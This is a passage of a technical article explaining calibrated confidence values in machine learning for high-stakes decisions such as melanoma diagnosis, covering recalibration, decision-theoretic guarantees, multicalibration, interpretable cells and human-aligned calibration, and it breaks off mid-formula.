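# Calibrated and interpretable confidence values in high-stakes machine learning

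## What a confidence value says and what calibration means

A confidence value is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning model attaches to a prediction, meant as the chance that the prediction is right or that some event will happen. Hospitals, lenders, courts and weather services use models that produce these numbers, and usually a person, the decision-maker, has to act on them. For example, a doctor might photograph a patient's mole and have a model report a 70% chance that it is malignant. The mole either is malignant or is not, and a biopsy can settle which, but the doctor cannot confirm the 70% by examining this one mole more closely.

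A classifier is a function that assigns each case a label, such as "malignant" or "benign". Most classifiers compute a score and then choose the label according to whether the score passes a threshold. Different classifiers use different scales for their scores. For example, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, scores a case by its distance from the boundary between two classes, which is not a probability.

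A score between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a probability. Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial skin camera with a built-in neural network, gives each lesion a score from 0 to 1 and marks 0.50 and above as suspicious. *Patients poorly recognize lesions of concern that are malignant melanomas* (Climstein, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to the maker's manual, the score indicates how similar a lesion is to typical malignant tumours in a database. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) compares these scores with biopsies of 373 lesions that doctors at two Australian clinics already suspected. Of the 192 lesions scoring 0.50 or more, 72 (37.5%) were melanomas. A doctor who took the scores for probabilities would have expected at least half. This shortfall does not count as a calibration failure,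 because a score becomes a confidence value only when someone offers it as a probability, and the maker had not done so.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with observed frequency. Write f(X) for the value the model gives to a case X, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Calibration then requires, for every value p that the model gives out,

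P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

Calibration means that, among all the cases that receive the value p, a fraction p turn out positive. *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian and Urner, 2024) calls such a group of cases a cell. For the doctor, the cell is every patient whose lesion receives 0.70. Among 100 of these patients, about 70 have a malignant lesion (chance alone will usually put the count between 61 and 79). The doctor has learned that the patient belongs to this group, whose members may have little in common apart from the number. Torabian and Urner point out that calibration does not imply that 70% of the lesions that *look like this one* are malignant.

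Whether a confidence value refers to the event or to the prediction matters only when there are more than two possible answers. With two, a 0.30 chance of malignancy is a 0.70 chance that "benign" is right. Suppose instead that a model gives 0.70 to melanoma, 0.20 to an ordinary mole and 0.10 to a harmless keratosis. One common standard requires only that the top diagnosis be right in 70% of the cases where its figure is 0.70, so it gives a doctor no assurance about the second most likely diagnosis. A stricter standard requires all three figures to match how often each diagnosis is correct among cases with the same three figures. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in their survey *Classifier Calibration* that researchers do not always appreciate how much weaker the first standard is.

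### Origins in weather forecasting

Meteorologists checked probabilities this way long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table, published by Cleve Hallenbeck in 1920, that groups 123 rain forecasts by probability and shows how often rain followed in each group. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

Thirty years later, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) did the same for 85 forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it followed only about half of the forecasts between 0.80 and 1.00. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. The paper also introduced what became the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

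*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the definition that later writers quote: a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, events assigned a probability of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. The definition uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it applies as easily to predictions about moles as to predictions about rain. It doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a particular day, which nobody can observe and forecasters might never agree on. Dawid also proved that a forecaster who learns the outcomes day by day, and whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated, however bad the record looks. A forecaster's own belief that they are well calibrated is therefore poor evidence of calibration, and somebody has to check the outcomes.

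### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct after a threshold turns scores into labels. Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones, regardless of the scores' exact values. Neither property implies calibration or follows from it. Three imaginary models show this on 100 lesions, 30 of them malignant.

| Scores the model gives | Calibrated? | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | Chance that a random malignant lesion outscores a random benign one (ties count half) |
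|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to every lesion | Yes | 70% | 50% |
| 0.51 to every malignant lesion, 0.49 to every benign one | No | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 to 40 lesions (24 malignant), 0.10 to the other 60 (6 malignant) | Yes | 78% | 79% |

The model in the top row always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. It is perfectly calibrated because all the lesions fall in a single cell and 30% of them are malignant. But it cannot tell one patient from another, and it gets its respectable-looking accuracy by calling every lesion benign, so it misses all 30 cancers. The model in the middle row, adapted from a construction of Torabian and Urner, classifies every lesion correctly. Yet a doctor who read 0.51 as a coin toss would be badly wrong, since every lesion with that value is malignant.

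Forecasters have known from the start that a constant forecast can be calibrated without being good. Brier worked through ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Stating 0.3 every time would have given a penalty of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, assuming the forecaster knew the frequency in advance. The actual forecaster, who varied the number from one occasion to the next, received a penalty of 0.19. Dawid also conceded that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) observe in *CalArena* that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace its output with a constant.

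### Two kinds of uncertainty behind one number

A calibrated confidence of 0.70 can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcome that remains once the model has all the information it uses about a case. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, especially about the right probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. In a breast-cancer diagnosis example from *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020), an unreliable clinical test adds aleatoric uncertainty, while a training set with few young patients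 adds epistemic uncertainty when the model assesses a young patient.

Suppose two patients both receive a confidence value of 0.70. The training data held thousands of lesions like the first patient's, and 70% of them were malignant. The second patient's lesion is of a rare type, and two explanations fit the few known examples equally well. Under one, the chance of malignancy is 0.95, and under the other it is 0.45, so the average is 0.70. Such averaging is ordinary practice. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how even *Bayesian* methods, which keep a distribution over possible probabilities, average it to produce a point prediction.

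Researchers often split the total with entropy, a measure of uncertainty on which a fair coin flip counts as one bit:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty if one knew the right explanation + information that the right explanation would give about the outcome.

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. The doctor sees a confidence of 0.70 for both patients, and both have a total uncertainty of 0.88 bits. Almost all of the first patient's uncertainty is aleatoric, while the second patient's is 0.64 bits aleatoric and 0.24 bits epistemic.

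Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must decide immediately. It matters when the doctor can wait, refer the patient or order another test, because information about rare lesions could change the second patient's number substantially.

Aleatoric uncertainty can sometimes be reduced, and more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the two are usually described that way. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty; a blood test might separate lesions that look identical in a photograph. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected. In the proof, a hidden coin flip determines the answer in one region, but all the training data come from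 another region, where the labels give no information about the flip. A million more examples from the second region leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while a single example from the first removes it. A clinical counterpart might be a model whose developers keep collecting images from adults and then apply it to children.

Researchers disagree about how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each assigning full probability to a different answer. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain.

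### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores to match observed frequencies in held-out data, which are cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. It leaves the model unchanged and learns a curve that maps each old score to a new one. Platt scaling, originally developed to turn the distances of support vector machines into probabilities, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the new value as σ(az + b), where z is the old value p expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling has one parameter, t, and uses σ(z/t). With t = 2, a value of 0.90 becomes 0.75, 0.10 becomes 0.25, and 0.50 stays the same. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that accuracy does not change, because the most likely answer remains the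 same. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape and fits the never-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes. It can correct any distortion that keeps cases in the right order, but it overfits more easily. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth curves generally beat stepped ones. On two-class problems with older models for tabular data, no method consistently improved on the original scores. None of these curves can add discrimination, because two patients who shared a score before the adjustment still share one after it.

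### High stakes and three demands

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong decision can do someone serious harm that is hard to undo, such as a missed melanoma, a needless operation or a prison term. Small errors in a confidence value can matter a good deal in these settings. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a cancer system that hands a case to a doctor whenever the estimated chance of a wrong prediction exceeds 0.05. If its confidence values are too low, the doctor spends limited time on cases the system had right. Some patients get unnecessary treatment and others miss treatment they need if the values are too high.

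False positives and false negatives are rarely equally harmful, which tempts developers to build caution into the confidence value. *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network* presents a model whose confidence differs from the observed frequency by 0.15 on average (its expected calibration error). The paper defends the resulting overestimate of malignancy as intentional because it helps to avoid missed cancers. That aim is sensible, but raising the confidence value is the wrong way to pursue it, because a doctor who reads an inflated 0.70 cannot tell how much of it is caution. A clinic that fears missed cancers can instead keep the value calibrated and order biopsies at 0.10 rather than 0.50.

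A person who has to act on a confidence value needs it to be calibrated, useful for the decision, and interpretable. A value is useful if it differs between patients in ways that bear on what the doctor should do. The constant 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but not useful in this sense. A value is interpretable if the doctor can tell which group of patients the 70% describes and draw the right conclusion from it. Torabian and Urner doubt that most complex models provide interpretable values, since a user who sees 0.70 doesn't know which other cases received the same value. They call the promise of calibration "meaningless" when the user doesn't know this.

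## Why calibrated probabilities support decisions, and where the guarantee stops

Whether a clinic should treat at a confidence value of 0.10 or 0.50 depends on how bad its two possible mistakes are. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) and C_FN the cost of a miss (failing to treat an ill one), each counted relative to the right decision for that patient. If the chance of illness is p, treating costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and waiting costs p × C_FN. Treating is therefore cheaper when

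p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on the harm of a missed melanoma. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from a chosen threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

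Now suppose a model gives a patient 0.15 when the true risk is 0.05. The doctor treats, with an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, when waiting would have had an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. If the true risk had been 0.40, the model's error would have been larger but harmless, because the doctor would have treated anyway. An error in a confidence value harms this decision only if it moves the value across the threshold. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which it rains after 20% of the forecasts of 0.4 and 80% of the forecasts of 0.6. Every forecast is off by 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above loses nothing. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 would also take one whenever the forecast is 0.4, and 80% of those days are dry.

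Persistent errors can make a model worse than no model. If 5% of patients were ill and the model gave every patient a probability of 0.15, the doctor would treat everyone, and the loss would be more than twice that of treating nobody. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes this problem and the opposite case, in which underestimated risks leave a clinic worse off than if it had treated everyone.

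### One number for users with different costs

Calibration rules out these losses for anyone who relies on the confidence value alone. Of 100 patients who receive 0.15 from a calibrated model, 15 are ill. If treating a healthy patient costs 1 and waiting when a patient is ill costs 9, treating all 100 costs 85 and waiting costs 135. A doctor who takes the 0.15 at face value calculates the same totals before seeing any outcome. The same holds for other cells, costs and actions, because an action's average cost within a cell depends only on the share of patients there who are ill. The action with the lowest cost according to the confidence value therefore has the lowest actual cost on average. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves more generally that acting on a calibrated value as if it were the true probability is optimal, on average,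 among all rules that use only that value.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides the promise of calibration into "no surprises" (the average loss is what the user expected) and "no regrets" (no other way of turning confidence values into actions would have led to a lower loss). *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model is calibrated if and only if no user who trusts it has swap regret, which is what a user could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently replacing one action with another. If a model is miscalibrated, some possible user therefore loses by trusting it.

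Calibration lets a company build a model without knowing how its users weigh different errors. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a skin-disease model used by many healthcare providers, whose treatments and priorities differ and may change over time. If the model gives a calibrated probability of 0.15, a clinic with a treatment threshold of 0.10 treats and a clinic with a threshold of 0.20 waits. Each decision is right by the clinic's own standards, and neither clinic has to tell the company its threshold. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) describes calibration as a bridge between the experts who build models and the people who use them.

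Developers could instead train a model for particular costs, for example by changing the share of healthy patients in the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how large this change should be for two classes, but argues that the change has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian methods produce. Even where the change works, the model suits only users with those costs.

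Höltgen's argument in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), like Dawid's definition of calibration, does not require a "true" probability for each case. A user can work out from calibrated values how many events will happen, but not which ones. For 100 patients at 0.15 and 100 at 0.30, the values add up to 45 expected illnesses. If all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful, a doctor needs only such counts to compare two policies. Höltgen proves that the policy with the better expected total will also have the better actual total, provided that the values predict the right count within each set of cases that have the same stakes.

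That condition is easy to violate. A young patient may lose more years of life to a missed melanoma than an older patient would, and ordinary calibration does not ensure that predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of melanoma among young patients.

The argument also assumes that the user cares about the total or average result, but some users care more about avoiding disasters. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that almost all work on calibration and decisions assumes a risk-neutral user. A risk-averse user might want the best result they can secure with 95% probability. Simeone shows that such a user can work from a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The user picks the action whose worst result across the listed answers is least bad, and loses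 nothing by choosing this way if the list is suitably designed.

### Groups within a cell

Even for a risk-neutral user, the guarantee holds only on average over everyone who receives the same value. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.15 to 200 patients, 100 older and 100 younger, and the costs are again 1 and 9.

| Patients given 0.15 | Ill | Cost of treating all of them | Cost of waiting with all of them |
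|---|---|---|---|
| 100 older patients | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| 100 younger patients | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| All 200 | 30 | 170 | 270 |

A doctor who sees only the 0.15 should treat everyone, for a loss of 170. A doctor who also knows each patient's age could treat the older patients and wait with the younger ones, for a loss of 120. Although this model is perfectly calibrated, each younger patient is in the same position as the patient above whose true risk was 0.05. The guarantee covers only decisions based on the confidence value alone.

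Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as a remedy. Choose a collection of groups. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every value p that the model gives to members of S,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p and X is in S) = p,

up to a small tolerance. The model in the table fails, because the frequency is 0.25 among the older patients and 0.05 among the younger ones. If it gave those two values instead, it would pass for both groups, and the doctor would treat only the older patients.

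Calibration within a few broad groups, such as the racial groups at issue in disputes over criminal risk scores, still allows some unfairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a lender whose model gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The model is calibrated within the community, but the lender refuses everyone in it, including members who would reliably repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within each of a collection of overlapping groups, which can be very large. The collection might include every sufficiently large group defined by some combination of four attributes. If one of those combinations identifies the reliable borrowers, the lender's model does not meet the requirement.

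An algorithm can make an existing model multicalibrated by correcting it repeatedly. It searches for a group and a predicted value where the observed frequency differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance, shifts those predictions, and searches again. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process eventually ends, and the final model is no less accurate than the original. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the groups get smaller or the tolerance gets tighter.

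A model cannot be multicalibrated for every conceivable group, because that would require correct predictions for each individual, which it cannot learn from a small sample. It also cannot protect a group that nobody can identify in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts for ten days that give one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that the forecasts were too gloomy for its two sunny days, but nothing had distinguished those days beforehand. A healthy patient who was given 0.25 could make the same complaint, but nothing had distinguished that patient beforehand either.

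Verma and colleagues prove that when a model must perform well on several populations at once, even the best possible model can be better calibrated for some populations than for others. If identical-looking lesions carry a 5% risk at one hospital and a 15% risk at another, no single predicted risk for them can be calibrated at both.

### Many diagnoses, few actions

The guarantee described so far for yes-or-no outcomes extends to many possible diagnoses only under the strict standard, which covers the model's whole list of probabilities. A model that rounds to the nearest tenth can give 11 different values for a yes-or-no question, but 8,008 different lists for seven skin conditions. Checking the standard requires enough patients for each list. The data needed grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses, which is why Zhao and colleagues consider the strict standard infeasible in such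 cases.

Developers often calibrate only the probability of the top diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues prove that this weaker standard is exactly what a user needs when the only choices are to name a diagnosis or to say "I don't know" at a fixed loss.

Their alternative, decision calibration, limits the number of actions rather than the number of diagnoses. Suppose a doctor can treat, monitor or discharge a patient. The doctor's loss function, which scores how bad each action is for each diagnosis, divides all the possible lists of probabilities into three regions, one for each action. For the predicted average loss to be correct, the average probabilities need to match the observed frequencies only in these three regions, not in all 8,008 cells. Since the developer doesn't know the doctor's loss function, the match must hold for every division into three regions that some loss function could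 produce. The boundaries between such regions are always flat, which restricts the possible divisions enough that the data needed grow only polynomially with the number of actions and diagnoses.

For every user with that number of actions, a decision-calibrated model guarantees that the expected cost of the user's decisions is correct on average and that the user would not do better by adopting the decision rule of someone with different costs. Zhao and colleagues tested a recalibration algorithm for this property on images of seven skin conditions, using a neural network that was about 90% accurate. In an example with a choice between treatment and no treatment, the original probabilities would generally have led a hospital to expect a far lower cost than it would actually have incurred. After recalibration, the expected and actual costs almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets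 of costs with three actions, recalibration narrowed the gap between expected and actual cost but improved the decisions themselves only slightly, so the main gain was that a hospital could foresee its losses. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to a provider who treats many patients and does not extend to each patient.

A decision-calibrated model is compatible with many possible rates at which each outcome follows each list of probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues prove that taking the probabilities at face value gives the best result in the worst of these possibilities. With weaker guarantees, a cautious user should sometimes depart from the stated value. For example, suppose we know only that a model is calibrated on average across values from 0.05 to 0.15, and that those values average 0.09. A cautious doctor with a threshold of 0.10 should then wait with every patient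 in that band, including one given 0.14.

In an experiment on staffing a bike-sharing service, where the model had a different partial guarantee, this kind of caution reduced the average payoff only slightly on ordinary data, from 0.474 with the rule that trusts the forecast to 0.463 with the cautious rule. When outcomes were chosen to hurt the trusting rule, the cautious rule's payoff was higher, at 0.412 compared with 0.393.

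### Guarantees for unknown users

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so a developer who doesn't know the users needs a limit on how much any of them could lose. A good score on a standard accuracy measure does not guarantee such a limit. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves this with an example that can be restated for 100 patients, 50 of them ill. A model gives each patient either 0 or 1 and correctly classifies 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. Its average Brier penalty is 0.20 (here on a scale from 0 to 1), which is better than the 0.25 for giving everyone the base rate of 0.50. Suppose a doctor loses 1 for each false alarm and 9 for each miss. Following the model leads to 10 false alarms and 10 misses, for a total loss of 100. With the base rate alone, the doctor would treat everyone and lose only 50.

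Recalibration would fix this example by changing the model's 1s to 0.8 and its 0s to 0.2. Both values are above 0.1, so the doctor would treat everyone. Switching to another score would not solve the problem in general. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule (one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the true probability) has the same weakness for some user. Even a score that averages over many decision thresholds can look good when the loss at one of them is large.

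U-calibration error is the most that any user, with payoffs limited to a fixed range, could have gained by ignoring the forecasts and acting on the base rate. If it is close to zero, every user does at least about as well with the forecasts as with the base rate. Good calibration is enough to ensure this, because U-calibration error is at most four times the calibration error, but it isn't necessary.

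Zero U-calibration error is a modest guarantee. In another example from Hu and Wu, half of the forecasts are 0.25 and the event never follows them, while the other half are 0.75 and the event always follows. The U-calibration error is zero, yet a doctor with a treatment threshold of 0.1 would treat all 100 patients, 50 of them needlessly. Recalibrating the forecasts to 0 and 1 would have prevented all 50 mistakes.

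Hu and Wu therefore compare the forecasts with their own recalibrated version instead of with the base rate. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the largest average payoff that recalibration could add for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a calibrated model, and when it is small, no user loses much through miscalibration. It lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. If confidence differs from observed frequency by 0.10 on average, the worst-affected user loses between 0.01 and 0.20 per decision.

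Nobody can estimate this loss reliably from a finite sample. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model whose values are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so that no two cases in a sample share a value. Someone who knew the outcomes could replace each value with the outcome that followed it. The loss measured on the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, even though the true loss is zero.

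Researchers have found two ways around this obstacle. Gopalan and colleagues consider only certain corrections made in hindsight, for example those that follow a curve that never decreases, as in Platt scaling and isotonic regression. The loss can then be estimated, but the guarantee does not cover miscalibration that such curves cannot fix. Bairaktari and colleagues allow every correction but require the user, roughly speaking, to round the value before acting on it. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, gives an upper limit on the regret of any user who does this. The rounding can be coarse. In an older version of the approach, the number of steps is roughly the cube root of the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases that means about ten steps, and a doctor with a threshold of 0.1 would have to treat 0.11 and 0.19 as the same value.

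## When a calibrated number still misleads its reader

The guarantees so far cover a user who applies a fixed rule to the confidence value, such as treating every patient whose value is above 0.10. Most doctors also try to understand what the value means for the individual patient, and they weigh it against their own opinion. A calibrated value can mislead them at either step.

### Five requirements for a readable value

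To address the problem that users rarely know which cases share a value, Torabian and Urner list five things that a model would need in order to give people confidence values they can understand:

1. The model is calibrated.
2. Some threshold turns its values into the most accurate labels possible.
3. Each case receives its true probability, meaning the share of positives among all cases with the same features.
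4. There are few cells, and the user can recognise which cases belong to each.
5. The values are monotone: a case with a higher true probability never receives a lower value than a case with a lower one.

The fifth requirement reflects how people compare cases. A doctor who sees 0.57 for one patient and 0.89 for another may not know how to interpret either figure, but will probably conclude that the second patient is more likely to be ill. Calibration doesn't justify that conclusion, because it constrains only the average within each cell. Some of the patients at 0.89 could have a true probability of 0.50.

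A model can be calibrated and classify patients as accurately as possible without giving their true probabilities. The earlier model was calibrated, though it gave 0.15 both to older patients with a 25% risk and to younger patients with a 5% risk. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label everyone healthy, and no other labelling would be more accurate. Yet 0.15 was not the true probability for either age group.

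A stricter form of monotonicity closes this gap by also requiring cases with the same value to have the same true probability. Torabian and Urner prove that a model gives every case its true probability if and only if it is both calibrated and strictly monotone. For example, if a model meets both conditions, all the patients who receive 0.70 have the same true probability, by strict monotonicity. The share of them who are ill therefore equals that probability. By calibration, this share is 0.70, so their true probability is also 0.70.

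Nobody can check strict monotonicity directly, because nobody observes true probabilities. Torabian and Urner instead use a measure of discrimination, which stays high as long as the model puts cases in the right order.

A model with few cells often can't match every patient's true probability. If those probabilities take a thousand different values, a model that matches them has a thousand cells, and a developer who wants fewer must merge some. Torabian and Urner prove that merging two cells, and giving everyone in them the weighted average of the two values, never increases the calibration error. However, merging can make the model's labels less accurate and its ranking of patients worse. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.40 to 100 patients and 0.80 to another 100. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels 140 of the 200 correctly. After a merger all 200 receive 0.60, so the model labels all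 of them ill, and only 120 labels are correct. The patients who had 0.40 also now rank above anyone with 0.45 or 0.55.

### What recognisable cells cost

A decision tree uses a series of questions about features to sort cases into cells, called leaves, whose definitions a person can read. All the cases in a leaf get the same value. A doctor could look up that 0.70 covers, say, patients over 60 whose lesion is wider than 6 millimetres and has changed in the past year.

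Torabian and Urner compared simple trees with three methods that can output infinitely many values, so no user could picture the cells. Two were Platt scaling and isotonic regression, applied to the scores of a support vector machine. The third, the probability calibration tree, also sorts cases into leaves, but its values vary within a leaf. They used 36 public datasets, on subjects from credit ratings to hand postures, with ten random splits of each. The table shows how many datasets each method performed best on. Ties count for every tied method, so most columns total more than 36.

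| Method | Accuracy | Discrimination | Expected calibration error | Calibration against the ten nearest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple decision tree | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Probability calibration tree | 31 | 32 | 26 | 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 24 | 28 | 14 | 9 |
| Platt scaling | 22 | 27 | 7 | 5 |

The simple tree roughly matched the two standard methods on accuracy. It did worst on discrimination, as expected, because it cannot rank two patients in the same leaf. Whether it was better calibrated than isotonic regression depends on the measure. The more complex tree beat the simple one in all four columns. Torabian and Urner consider this loss in performance worthwhile for interpretability, but counts of wins don't show how large the loss was on any dataset.

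They also devised a calibration measure on which the simple tree was best for all 36 datasets. This measure penalises every difference between a case's value and the average outcome in its leaf. A method that correctly gave different values to patients in the same leaf would be penalised, so the tree's result is less impressive than it looks.

No human readers took part in the experiment. It used cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, to choose how far to prune each tree, and a tree that predicts well may still have too many leaves for anyone to remember. One dataset describes each case by 240 pixel values. A leaf defined by the brightness of particular pixels is no easier to picture than a cell of a neural network, so the approach is better suited to models that use features doctors already work with than to models that use photographs.

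Some systems give the reader a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy found in *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) that recalibrating a model changes these maps. They produced maps for 2,500 images from each dataset, before and after recalibrating overconfident image classifiers. The maps changed for all four explanation methods they studied in detail, and changed most for two methods that use only the model's scores. One of these, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for the smallest mask that sharply lowers the score. It weighs the size of the mask against the score that remains, so rescaling the scores changes the mask it finds.

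The changes were mostly improvements. With Meaningful Perturbation, the maps became less noisy, and blurring the highlighted pixels reduced the model's score faster than before. Methods based on the model's internal gradients changed little. Scafarto and colleagues warn that researchers have no agreed way to judge an explanation and that their blurring test seems to favour methods that highlight whole regions. They assessed the maps' readability with a formula rather than by asking readers. They also left out several popular methods that had shown little effect in early trials, so their results apply more to the sensitive methods than to explanations in general.

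Even a good saliency map shows which parts of this lesion raised its score, but not which other patients received 0.70. Computing the confidence from similar past cases and showing them to the doctor would address that more directly.

### A doctor with a second opinion

A model could meet all five requirements and still mislead a doctor who knows something that the model doesn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, describe such a doctor mathematically. The doctor sees the features that the model uses and perhaps others, such as the patient's history. Before seeing the model's confidence, B, the doctor forms their own confidence, H, that the patient is ill. H takes one of a few levels, because behavioural studies suggest that people's confidence comes in a few distinct steps. H is also informative, meaning that illness never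 becomes less common as H rises. The doctor then sees B and decides whether to treat.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational doctor's decisions are monotone. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when the doctor's own confidence and the model's confidence are both 0.7 would also treat that patient if both were 0.8. Most people would use two estimates of the chance of illness this way. Their central theorem is that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is informative, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy.

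Suppose a model's only input is whether a lesion has a regular or an irregular border. The model assigns 0.4 to the 200 patients with a regular border and 0.6 to the 200 with an irregular border. The doctor's own confidence is low for half of each group and high for the other half.

| Doctor's own confidence | Model's confidence 0.4 | Model's confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 of 100 malignant | 25 of 100 malignant |
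| High | 10 of 100 malignant | 95 of 100 malignant |

The model is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients at 0.4 have a malignant lesion, as do 120 of the 200 at 0.6. These are also the true probabilities given the border, and the two cells are easy to recognise, so the model meets all of Torabian and Urner's requirements. The doctor's confidence is also slightly informative, since 47.5% of the low-confidence patients and 52.5% of the high-confidence patients have a malignant lesion.

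If each correct decision earns one point, a doctor who follows the model alone earns 240 of 400 points, and one who ignores the model earns 210. The best monotone policy treats only when both values are high and earns 290 points, or 72.5%. The best policy overall also treats when both are low and earns 330 points, or 82.5%. No monotone policy can match it, because a doctor following a monotone policy who treats when both values are low must treat everyone, which earns 200 points.

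The model's 0.4 misleads because it is an average over two very different groups. It is too low by 0.30 for patients about whom the doctor has low confidence and too high by 0.30 for the others. A doctor who knew all four frequencies would use them, and could rationally treat when both values are low. The theorem matters for a doctor who doesn't know the frequencies and takes higher numbers to mean greater risk.

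The theorem shows that such situations exist, not how often they occur in practice, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the constructions in their proof "very stylized". A single reversal is enough to cause a loss, but only if the two risks fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. In the example, the threshold is 50%, and patients at 0.4 have a 70% risk when the doctor's confidence is low and a 10% risk when it is high. For a clinic with a threshold of 10%, treating all 400 patients is an optimal policy and also a monotone one, so the reversal causes no loss.

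### Human-alignment

The remedy that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose is to rule out such reversals. A model's confidence is human-aligned if the event never becomes less likely as the model's confidence and the doctor's own confidence both rise, or as one rises while the other stays the same:

If h and b each stay the same or increase, the probability that Y = 1 given H = h and B = b does not decrease.

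The example violates this twice. When the doctor's confidence is low, the frequency of malignancy falls from 70% to 25% as the model's confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. When the model's confidence is 0.4, the frequency falls from 70% to 10% as the doctor's confidence rises from low to high.

Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is as good as any policy that uses both values. If alignment is only approximate, the loss has a limit. Let α be the largest drop in probability that remains after setting aside up to a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of H. Some monotone policy then loses, on average, no more than

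α × (gain from treating an ill patient + 1.5 × gain from not treating a healthy one),

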